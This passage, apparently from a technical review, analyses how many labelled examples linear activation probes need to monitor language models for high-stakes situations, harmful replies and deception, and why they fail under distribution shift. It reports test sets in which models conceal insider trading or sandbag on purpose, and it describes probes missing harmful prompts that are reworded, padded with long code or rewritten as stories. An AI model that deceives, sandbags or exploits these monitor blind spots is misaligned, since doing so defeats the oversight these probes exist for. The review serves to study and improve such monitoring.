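A learning curve with several points is a better test than a single average. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. The probes computed a linear score for each token from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and combined the scores with a softmax-weighted average. The test data were 6,462 conversations in 14 balanced sets. Performance on a further 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations determined when training stopped, so a developer with only ten labels could not have copied the procedure exactly.

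The AUROC formula predicts the shape of such a curve. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC, and let n be the total number of training examples in two equal classes. The formula then becomes

1/z² = A + C/n

where A comes from the signal-noise overlap and C from the training noise. Two measurements are enough to find A and C, and the formula then gives every other point on the curve. It keeps this form even if the training conversations differ systematically from the test conversations, because the difference only changes A and C.

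The table applies this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of Checkervarty's four generators, with a prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The values for 10 and 590 examples determine A and C, and the rest are predictions.

| Training examples | High-stakes: measured | High-stakes: formula | Harmful: measured | Harmful: formula | Instruction: measured | Instruction: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
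| 10 | 0.794 | fitted | 0.651 | fitted | 0.585 | fitted |
| 30 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.653 | 0.645 |
| 80 | 0.913 | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| 110 | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.838 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| 170 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| 350 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
| 590 | 0.928 | fitted | 0.907 | fitted | 0.932 | fitted |

For high-stakes situations, the formula is within 0.02 of every measurement for all four generators. For instruction-following, it is within 0.04 for three generators and 0.06 for the fourth. This is good agreement for a formula derived for the mean-difference probe, but other smooth curves with two adjustable numbers might fit equally well. The formula also only fills in the curve between two known ends, which is much easier than predicting the curve from the activations.

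The formula clearly fails for harmful replies, where its prediction at 30 examples is too low by 0.07 to 0.19, depending on the generator. Tripling the number of examples can multiply z by at most √3, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.651 at ten examples should reach at most 0.75 at 30, but it reached 0.85. The problem seems specific to very small samples from the detailed prompt. With a general prompt, the probes for harmful replies started at 0.70 to 0.77 with ten examples, and their improvement at 30 stayed within the √3 limit. This may be because the detailed prompt spread ten examples over four kinds of conversation, so one class could easily lack a kind that the other had.

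Probes also sometimes needed more examples when the examples mixed several kinds of conversation. Checkervarty found that, for all three concepts, 7 to 17 examples of a single kind typically gave half of the eventual improvement on that kind. A mixed set needed about five times as many for instruction-following, which had six kinds, but no more than a single-kind set for high-stakes situations. With real examples instead of synthetic ones, mixed sets needed 4.7 times as many for instruction-following and 1.5 times as many for high-stakes situations.

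Both results are consistent with the theory. If K kinds of example differ from the negatives in perpendicular directions, averaging them divides the overlap by K but leaves the training noise unchanged. The probe then needs roughly K times as many labels to get halfway to its plateau, which is also lower. If all the kinds share a direction, a mixed set works as well as a set of one kind.

Checkervarty also found that none of the examined properties of the test activations predicted how many labels a probe needed for half the improvement any better than the concept's average did. The estimates of that number were noisy, and for a third of the curves the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten, so the analysis could have missed a real relationship. Still, Checkervarty found nothing comparable to Sorscher and colleagues' success in predicting errors on images from measured geometry.

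Wu and Wei measured much longer learning curves, from 32 to a million labels, on 20 models. They built six data sets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, and tested on 36,000 examples per task. With few labels, truth judgement was near chance for every Qwen2.5 model they tested, in sharp contrast to results on the public data sets. Their simpler probe was ridge logistic regression on the last token at one layer, while the other, CC++, uses every layer at every token.

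Wu and Wei describe each curve by the fraction of the distance from chance to the eventual AUROC that a probe has covered. At first this fraction grows like n^g, where n is the number of labels. For a mean-difference probe near chance, AUROC minus 0.5 is proportional to √n, so g should start at 0.5. Further along, the theoretical curve's best-fitting exponent rises towards 1. On truth judgement, Wu and Wei's single fitted value for the last-token probe on Qwen2.5 was 0.61, which is inside that range. The values for CC++ were 0.81 to 1.02, but CC++ takes the highest of its smoothed token scores, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

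### Why larger models need fewer labels

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models and found that larger models often did better with the same number of positives, especially with 1 to 10, although the trend had exceptions. In Hall and colleagues' simulation with a fixed signal, by contrast, every added coordinate made classification harder, which on its own would mean that wider models need more labels.

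Wu and Wei's results are clearer. On truth judgement, the CC++ probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its final AUROC on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only 240 on Qwen2.5-72B. Across the seven model sizes, the number of labels needed was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the parameter count. The final error (1 − AUROC) also fell, from 0.18 on the smallest model to 0.056 on the largest.

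Under the formula, a larger model can need fewer labels if the signal Δ grows fast enough. When training noise dominates, the number of labels needed for a given AUROC is proportional to tr(Σ²)/Δ², or d/Δ² with unit variances. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, d grows about ninefold, from 896 to 8,192. If Δ stayed fixed, the largest model would need about nine times as many labels as the smallest. If Δ grew in proportion to d, as Hall and colleagues' theorem assumes, it would need about one-ninth as many. To match the measured 34-fold reduction, Δ would have to be about 18 times as large relative to the noise variance.

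This calculation is rough, because CC++ isn't a mean-difference probe and real variances are very unequal. But it shows that results from larger models don't contradict the idea that more dimensions hurt unless the signal stays fixed as models grow. Wu and Wei didn't report Δ or the covariance, so the growth in signal is inferred from the learning curves and can't also count as evidence for the theory. A model can also have more parameters without being wider. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 coordinates, so comparing their curves would show how much improves without any change in d.

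McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes did better on wider models, using a full training set of about 8,000 synthetic conversations. Their high-stakes probe reached an average AUROC of 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 coordinates), 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B (5,376) and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B (8,192). The models come from two families, so width is only one of several differences between them.

Within a single model, extra inputs can still hurt when labels are scarce. On Qwen2.5-7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe did better than CC++ on truth judgement up to about 9,100 labels, after which CC++ did better. Using more layers adds many noisy coordinates that partly repeat the same signal, whereas a better model may represent the concept more strongly. The probes also pool tokens differently, so the number of weights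 may not be the only cause.

### Raising the signal instead of adding labels

The formula also implies that a stronger signal can replace labels. If Δ doubles while the noise stays the same, a probe limited by training noise needs only a quarter as many examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested a method that may work this way. They followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a ridge logistic probe on the last token's activation in GPT-4o.

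Tillman and Mossing tested probes for harassment and violence (522 examples each), GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions (2,030) and sentiment in film reviews (1,706), varying the number of positive examples in balanced training sets. Adding the question was broadly the most label-efficient method across the tasks, and its advantage over the same probe without the question was largest with few labels. The number of coordinates was the same with and without the question, so the improvement came from what the activation contained. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. They didn't measure Δ, so their results don't test whether the theory explains the size of the gain.

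The added question requires extra computation at run time, so the probe loses some of its main advantage. A developer with few labels could also ask the model the question directly and use its answer. Tillman and Mossing found this to be a strong baseline that needs no labels, although every type of probe could beat it with enough training data. Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the question didn't help, and on the harassment and violence tasks it tended to make the answers worse.

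McKenzie and colleagues saved labels differently, by training a probe on synthetic conversations and then continuing to train it on real ones from the kind of data it would monitor. Just 32 real conversations, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe's average AUROC on four test sets. Even with 256 real conversations, it did better than a probe trained only on the real data. Training on the synthetic set gives a probe with little noise but a slightly wrong direction, while training on the small real set gives the right direction on average but with much more noise. Combining the sets reduces both problems, though McKenzie and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

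A strong signal could explain some successes with very few labels. According to Checkervarty, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected models with hidden backdoors using a probe built from a single contrast pair, and another group found truthfulness probes as accurate with ten samples per data set as with 800. In the worked example, one positive and one negative give an AUROC of only 0.69, but increasing Δ from 64 to about 300 would raise it to 0.99, even without pairing. The theory has no fixed minimum number of labels, so a few-label success contradicts it only if measurements also show that the signal is weak.

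Linear probes can separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly on held-out examples from the data set they were trained on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used deception probe from pairs of instructions in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), and Natarajan and colleagues used that method as their baseline. When Natarajan's team instead trained logistic probes on 80% of each of ten deception data sets and tested them on the remaining 20%, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes used most of the available labels, so the results don't show how quickly AUROC rises from the first few positives.

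### Do the linear methods agree, and does nearest neighbour lag?

In the fixed-sample limit, the mean difference, ridge logistic regression and the SVM all give the same direction, and nearest neighbour needs a larger Δ when the classes have different variances. Sorscher and colleagues' image experiments are consistent with these results, but there is little evidence on safety probes.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the best opportunity to test the theory's predictions. It covers 113 classification tasks, including spam, toxic comments and hate speech. The researchers trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using 2 to 1,024 examples, and tested them on at least 100 examples per task and 1,945 on average. Their methods included ridge logistic regression and nearest neighbour, but not the mean difference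 or the SVM.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly asked whether features from sparse autoencoders improve probes, and found that on average they didn't, whatever the number of labels. They chose a method for each task by cross-validation and reported its AUROC. At very small sample sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the researchers had little basis for choosing between them. With three or fewer examples, they had to choose settings by AUROC on the training set, where a linear probe can reach 1 whatever the labels are. Their small-sample averages therefore don't show whether nearest neighbour did worse than other methods. With about 1,024 examples, logistic regression most often came first.

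Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a probe closely related to the mean-difference probe. It scores an activation by its cosine with the positive mean minus its cosine with the negative mean, which rescales both means to length 1. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the positive mean contains much more noise and is therefore longer, so the probe's direction isn't quite m₊ − m₋. Tyagi and Heimersheim left tests of the mean difference itself and of LDA to future work.

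Two other results are consistent with the advice to average heavily when labels are few. Tillman and Mossing got the best results on their activations with a penalty 1,000 times stronger than Tyagi and Heimersheim's, although the effect of a penalty depends on how large the activations are. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging over tokens worked best with small training sets, while their softmax and attention probes needed more data to reach their best scores. The softmax probe has no more weights than the mean probe, so the number of weights can't fully explain why it needed more data. It concentrates on a few tokens, so it probably averages out less noise.

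### What nobody has tested on safety data

These experiments differ widely in size and method, but they have one gap in common.

| Experiment | Training labels | Probe | Test data | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1 to 150 positives, with equal negatives or with 340 or 1,750 | Ridge logistic, cosine, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes | Balanced held-out sets | AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
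| Checkervarty | 10 to 590, balanced | Linear with softmax pooling | 14 balanced sets | AUROC |
| Wu and Wei | 32 to 1,000,000, from pairs | Ridge logistic and CC++ | 36,000 examples per task | AUROC |
| McKenzie and colleagues, adaptation | 32 to 256 real, balanced, after about 8,000 synthetic | Attention and softmax | Four balanced sets | AUROC |
| Tillman and Mossing | Varying number of positives, balanced | Ridge logistic, with and without an added question | 522 to 2,030 examples per task | AUROC |
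| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2 to 1,024 | Method chosen by cross-validation | 1,945 examples per task on average | AUROC |

None of the measures in the last column depends on the threshold learned in training. The prediction that a probe trained on five positives and 1,750 negatives will classify everything as negative at the midpoint therefore remains untested on safety data. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, but they also measured only AUROC. With a strong penalty, Tyagi and Heimersheim's balanced class weights should put the threshold near the midpoint, so counting how many test positives score above their probes' trained thresholds would be an easy way to test the prediction.

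McKenzie and colleagues examined calibration, meaning whether a score of 0.7, for example, corresponds to a 70% chance of being positive. Their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and calibration was especially poor on two of the six test sets. Unequal class sizes can't explain this, because the team trained the probes on matched pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. Thresholds can therefore be unreliable for other reasons too, which would complicate a test of the theory.

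Several other predictions also seem to have no direct test on safety probes:

- Correcting the threshold with the two covariance traces should restore accuracy on the rare class when the positives are independent.
- Two probes trained on separate sets of five examples per class should have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, even for the same behaviour.
- Mean-difference, ridge logistic and SVM probes should rank new examples almost equally well with a handful of labels, if no few directions dominate the variance.
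- The measured Δ, overlap and effective dimension should predict a safety probe's error, as they did for image categories.

Wu and Wei come closest to forecasting a probe's performance, but they don't use the geometry of the activations. They fit curves to probe error on the smaller models in a family and extrapolate to the next size. The predicted error, 1 − AUROC, was within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models already tested. The method doesn't require HDLSS theory, but it does require enough labels for the same task on at least three smaller models, so it can't be used for a behaviour with only five confirmed examples.

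## Why does a probe that works on its own data fail on other data?

The error formulas assume that new examples come from the same two populations as the training examples. Safety probes are often used where this assumption fails. For example, a researcher might train a deception probe on role-played lies and then use it to monitor an agent that trades shares. This mismatch between training data and new data is called distribution shift. With a small change, the AUROC formula accounts for it and separates the errors that more labels would remove from the errors that would remain.

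### The signal on new data

Let μ′ be the difference between the class means in the new data, and let Σ′ be the average within-class covariance there. For a probe with a fixed weight vector w,

AUROC ≈ Φ( w·μ′ / √(2wᵀΣ′w) )

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves this for any fixed direction, provided that the scores within each class are Gaussian. On the new data the signal is w·μ′, so it depends on the angle between w, the direction the probe learned, and μ′, the vector that separates the classes in that data.

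For the mean-difference probe, averaging over training sets as before gives

AUROC ≈ Φ( μ·μ′ / √(2[μᵀΣ′μ + tr(ΣΣ′)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)]) )

The class sizes appear only in the last term. With unlimited labels that term vanishes, and the AUROC reaches a ceiling of Φ(μ·μ′/√(2μᵀΣ′μ)). More labels from the original data can't raise the AUROC past this ceiling, even if a probe trained on the new data would do much better.

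Suppose half of Δ in the worked example comes from a feature peculiar to the training data, such as the tone that a role-play prompt produces. In the new data, a different feature in a perpendicular direction replaces it. The classes are as far apart as before, but μ′ is at 60 degrees to μ. The third column of the table shows the result. In the last column, the old feature also varies within both classes, with a variance of 100, because the new texts have many tones.

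| Examples per class | AUROC on training population | Signal at 60 degrees | Signal at 60 degrees, old feature varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.65 |

The change of angle alone halves the signal, and about four times as many labels make up for this while training noise dominates. When the old feature also varies, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.65, and five examples per class already come close to that. Collecting 20 times as much role-play data would raise an AUROC of 0.63 on the new data by less than 0.03.

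If μ·μ′ is negative, more labels make the ranking worse. Training noise alone pulls the average AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so a result well below 0.5 usually means that the two classes differ in opposite ways in the training data and the new data.

A shift can also move both new classes together, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the old threshold unsuitable. In the worked example, suppose both classes move 64 units, about the length of the noise in a single example, in the same random direction. All the scores then typically move by one standard deviation. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 9% of new negatives if the scores rose by that much, or 0.04% if they fell. This could help explain why thresholds did not transfer between data sets in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

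### From role-play to insider trading

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, tests this kind of transfer on deception. They trained a logistic probe on 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-play responses, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested it on three other data sets:

- Insider Trading Report, where the model acts as a trader and either admits or hides its use of inside information.
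- Insider Trading Confirm, where someone asks the model to confirm that it did not use inside information, after it has already hidden that it did.
- Sandbagging, where a prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

The role-play probe's AUROC on the three test populations was 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 respectively. Yoo and Skapars then kept only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Probes trained on the test populations using these components reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. These components therefore contained most of the information needed, but the role-play probe did not use it.

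They then searched for a smaller set of components that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on part of the target data. They always fitted the probe's weights to role-play and measured the final AUROC on target examples that the search had not used. The search stopped after 15, 8 and 14 components on average. The table leaves out Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe left little room for improvement.

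| Test set | Role-play probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels | Probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The probes in the middle three columns all learned from the same 231 labels and differ only in which directions they could use, which suggests that the choice of direction is the main problem. Having fewer inputs does not explain the improvement, because the same number of highest-variance components did far worse on both of these data sets. Removing leading components to reduce noise, as discussed earlier, is therefore a different remedy. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the full activations.

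The search with target labels is weaker evidence for a general deception subspace than it looks. Even if the role-play weights were random, about half of the components would have the right sign for the target by chance, and the search could keep those. Five components appeared in the lists for more than one target, but about four would be expected to if the three lists were random and had the same lengths. The search shows that a researcher who already has plenty of target labels can make role-play weights work.

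The selection by a language model is more informative because it used no target labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. One of these contrasted denials and innocent explanations with specific, incriminating details. A probe using the 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the role-play probe and the target-label search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

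Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that these results come from one layer of one model and one source data set. They also did not vary the number of role-play labels, so they cannot show how much of the original gap was training noise. The noise was probably a small part of the gap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) included the same role-play data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which used the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out examples from the data sets they were trained on, which would be impossible with a very noisy weight vector.

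### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues started from the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which is trained on simple facts paired with honest and dishonest instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception data sets, ranging from 0.374 on one part of MASK to 0.984 on a game where the prompt tells the model to lie. The universal probe mentioned earlier raised the average to 0.721, and the matched probes raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on the test populations were almost perfect on nine of the ten sets, so matching the instructions closed only about a third of the gap.

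The AUROC of 0.374 suggests that the signal w·μ′ was negative. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on that part of MASK to 0.697.

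To check whether matching works when the kind of deception is known in advance, they built synthetic test sets for 16 kinds. The matched probe beat the original on 12, but was among the three best probes on only eight. They also chose the best probe on half of a real data set and tested it on the other half. That probe was the best again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Matching seems to help, but the name of a kind of deception doesn't reliably predict which probe will detect it.

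In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement, such as empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on this reversed task had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

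Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the data sets together, and it worked about as well on each as a probe trained on that data set alone. So one direction worked for all the data sets, but training on one data set at a time did not find it. This is the clearest evidence that these failures come from the choice of direction.

Changing the model can cause a shift even when the texts stay the same. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The extra training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to have moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of the other kinds.

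### Comparing directions on new data

If a transferred probe fails because its direction is wrong for the new data, the angle between it and a probe trained on that data should predict how well it works. The ordinary cosine predicts this poorly because it counts thousands of directions along which the new activations barely vary and which hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues report an effective dimension under 100 for their activations, which have 8,192 coordinates.

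Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte instead weight the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the new data. This Mahalanobis cosine similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. They tested it in eight conditions, which varied the model, the layer and the subject. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

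Their measurements also support the AUROC formula. Most of the score distributions were close to Gaussian, and the measured AUROCs lay close to the predicted curve, with no fitted parameters. However, the prediction requires labelled data from the new population to train the second probe and measure μ′. It can explain a failure once those labels exist, but someone monitoring for an unseen kind of deception won't have them. The straight line also fits less well when the second probe is a mean-difference probe, explaining only 79% of the variation.

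### Phrasing instead of harm

A probe can fail on other data because it relies on a feature as simple as phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVM probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training data sets, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of malicious prompts.

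These two collections contain no harmless prompts, so a bad threshold alone could produce such numbers, even if the direction were right. Wang and colleagues also tested the same probes on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench attacks. One Gemma-3-27B probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and missed every HarmBench prompt. Raising its threshold to reach a 1% false-positive rate on Dolly would still catch no HarmBench prompts, so at least in that case the direction was wrong too.

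GPT-4o then made the malicious prompts harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

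The probes may have improved on the reworded prompts without detecting whether they were harmful, because a probe that recognises only the phrasing of its malicious training examples would also classify reworded prompts as harmless. Such a probe would also miss attacks phrased differently, as these probes did. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original data sets, so the probes could fit most of the training labels from wording alone. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, each model correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every data set.

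### Text that the monitored model did not write

Training text can also differ from the text in use because it came from a different source. Researchers call such text off-policy. Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied its effects in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty, they found that the method used to generate the training data had very different effects from one behaviour to another, and that it mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form.

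Deception is one of these behaviours. A false sentence that a researcher inserts as the model's reply may not produce the same activations as a lie that the model tells for a reason. Inserted sentences are easy to write, so a researcher can collect thousands and reduce the training noise almost to zero, but the probe would still learn the difference between inserted true and false sentences.

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on inserted text and tested them on responses that the model wrote itself. They gave each factual statement to the model as its own reply, once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. The choice of fact collection explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance, far less than the choice of instructions did. But every training set consisted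 of inserted text, so the experiment can't show how much training on the model's own lies would have improved the probes.

### A short attack in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues found that a change in prompt length was enough to make a probe fail. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on prompts that also contained large amounts of code. The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 200-token request contributes about 0.02% of the average, so it barely changes the score.

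The weight vector was not the main problem here, because another method that trains the weights in the same way missed only 1.73% of long attacks. In use, that method takes the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. It also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. We would expect more false alarms on longer texts, since they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. With independent Gaussian noise, the highest of 200 token scores averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8.

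Kramár and colleagues got the best balance between accuracy and training compute by changing how the probe combines tokens. Their design takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They trained it only on short prompts, and it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts as well did slightly better on both measures, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

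The new design still failed under some kinds of shift, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

### Do mean-difference probes transfer better?

The argument for using the mean-difference probe with few labels was that it averages out noise. It may also be more robust to distribution shift, because LDA and lightly penalised logistic regression give large weights to directions that vary little within the training classes. If those directions vary more in the new data, these probes degrade more than the mean-difference probe does.

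Several comparisons fit this explanation. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) combined probes from many layers of nine models and tested them on seven safety benchmarks. On data from the training benchmarks, mean-difference probes scored 0.043 AUROC lower than probes with trained boundaries. When the test benchmark was left out of training, the mean-difference and trained linear probes both averaged 0.889. Researchers commenting on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* also report that LDA did better than mean-difference probes on the training distribution but generalised worse.

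Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compared logistic regression with the mean difference on LLaMA2-7b-chat. When the training data included examples from the test data sets, logistic regression was 79.1% accurate and the mean difference 71.6%. On entirely new tasks, the figures were 69.2% and 70.5%. The mean difference lost much less accuracy, but it was only about one point better on the new tasks. Ying and colleagues also compared the two and chose logistic regression because it transferred better between their kinds of statement. The mean difference therefore has a smaller and less certain advantage under distribution shift than it has with few labels.

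### Varied examples or more of the same?

Label scarcity and distribution shift are related problems, because a few examples rarely cover every kind of input a monitor will be used on. If deception comes in four equally common kinds, five randomly chosen positive examples will include all four only about 23% of the time. A larger random sample would reduce training noise and cover more kinds.

The formula predicts that varied training text can help more than extra text of one kind. Suppose there are 20 kinds of training text. For each kind, half of Δ comes from a feature unique to that kind, and the other half is common to all of them. The new data vary along all 20 unique features, with variance 100. With 20 examples per class from a single kind, the AUROC on the new data is 0.64, and using 200 per class from that kind raises it only to 0.65. With 20 examples per class, one from each kind,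 it is 0.79, because averaging cancels most of what is unique to each kind.

Variety helps less when there are very few labels. With five examples per class, going from one kind of example to five raises the AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.66, because training noise still limits the probe. A researcher with five positives needs more examples as well as more variety.

Experiments on truthfulness support the preference for varied training data. When Liu and colleagues trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA alone, it was 82% accurate on that data set but averaged only 54% on eight others. Training on 41 data sets raised accuracy on new tasks to about 70%. As mentioned earlier, ten examples per data set worked as well as 800, but that is still about 400 examples in total, so the result doesn't show that ten labels are enough for a truth probe.

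To measure how much different kinds of conversation can replace one another, Checkervarty removed each kind in turn from the synthetic training set and tested the probe on it. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the remaining examples still gave 95% of the full set's improvement in AUROC, compared with 90% for harmful replies and about two-thirds for failures to follow instructions. With real examples, the figure for instruction failures fell to about half. Covering every kind of conversation therefore matters much more for some behaviours than for others.

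Checkervarty's results also include an error that more labels did not remove. Probes trained on real examples of one kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on that kind, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following examples from a general prompt, the average AUROC rose to 0.778 with 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 with 590. The mean-difference formula can't produce this fall while μ·μ′ is positive. Checkervarty trained the probe's weights by gradient descent, so with more data the probe may have started to use small peculiarities of the generated text.

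In the formula, variety helps only because all kinds of misbehaviour share part of their signal. Adding more known kinds will not help detect a new kind that shares nothing with them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found mixed results for guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe behaviour. More varied safety data reliably improved recall on some unfamiliar test sets, such as scheming, but had little or no benefit on others and sometimes reduced recall. Guard models are much larger than linear probes and learn differently, so these results may not carry over to probes. For probes, Ying and colleagues recommend the most varied training data possible but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

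## How can a researcher check whether the theory applies to a particular probe?

A researcher with five confirmed positives and 1,750 ordinary conversations can test many of the theory's assumptions on the ordinary conversations alone. Most of the predictions depend on the covariance, and 1,750 negatives are enough to estimate the parts of it that matter. The positives are needed mainly to estimate the signal, Δ. Unlabelled activations work almost as well as negatives if the behaviour is rare. With Δ = 64, a 1% share of positives adds only about 0.6 to the variance along μ.

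The table lists the checks in order, with predictions for the worked example (d = 4,096, unit variances and Δ = 64). The researcher trains on 750 of the negatives and keeps 1,000 to set the threshold. The covariance checks can use all 1,750.

| Check | Positives needed | Result if the theory holds | Result against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between examples | None for negatives, three or more for positives | Vary by about 1% | Several distinct distances, or unusually close pairs |
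| Spike ratio and effective dimension | None | Ratio near 0, dimension near 4,096 | Ratio near 1, or a dimension of only a few |
| Corrected estimate of Δ | At least two | 64, give or take 22 | Very different values from different sources of positives |
| AUROC with one, two and four training positives | Five or more | 0.76, 0.84 and 0.91 | A clearly different curve |
| AUROC with shuffled labels | A few for testing | 0.5 on average | An average far from 0.5 |
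| Cosine between probes from separate halves | At least four | 0.04, give or take 0.016 | A much higher or clearly negative value |
| Top 1% of held-out negative scores | None beyond training | Starts 2.3 standard deviations above the mean | Starts at 3 or more |

### Distances and angles

The simplest check is to measure the distances between many random pairs of negatives. If the simplex describes the data well, the distances should form a single narrow peak. Their relative spread is about 1/√(2 × effective dimension), or roughly 1% for an effective dimension of 4,096 and 10% for 48. Two or three separate peaks suggest that the overall size of the noise differs between examples, as in Kent's coin-toss counterexample.

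The ten pairwise distances between five positives should also be nearly equal. If two positives share a template that accounts for 10% of their noise variance, they will be about 5% closer together than other pairs, which is easy to see when the spread is 1%.

Angles need more care because subtracting the five positives' own mean makes the resulting vectors add up to zero. Their average cosine is then about −0.25, even when the noise is perfectly perpendicular. Subtracting a mean computed from other examples avoids this. Aoshima and Yata describe a related problem with principal components. When a component is estimated from a sample that includes an activation, that activation's score along the component contains its own squared length, which makes the score far too large.

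### Spikes and effective dimension

Covariance estimates from a few examples can show spikes that don't exist. The sample covariance of five positives has variance in only four directions, so in the worked example the variance in each appears to be about 1,000, although every true variance is 1.

The effective dimension has the opposite bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that if every coordinate is observed, the usual estimate from n examples is roughly

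1 / (1/n + 1/D)

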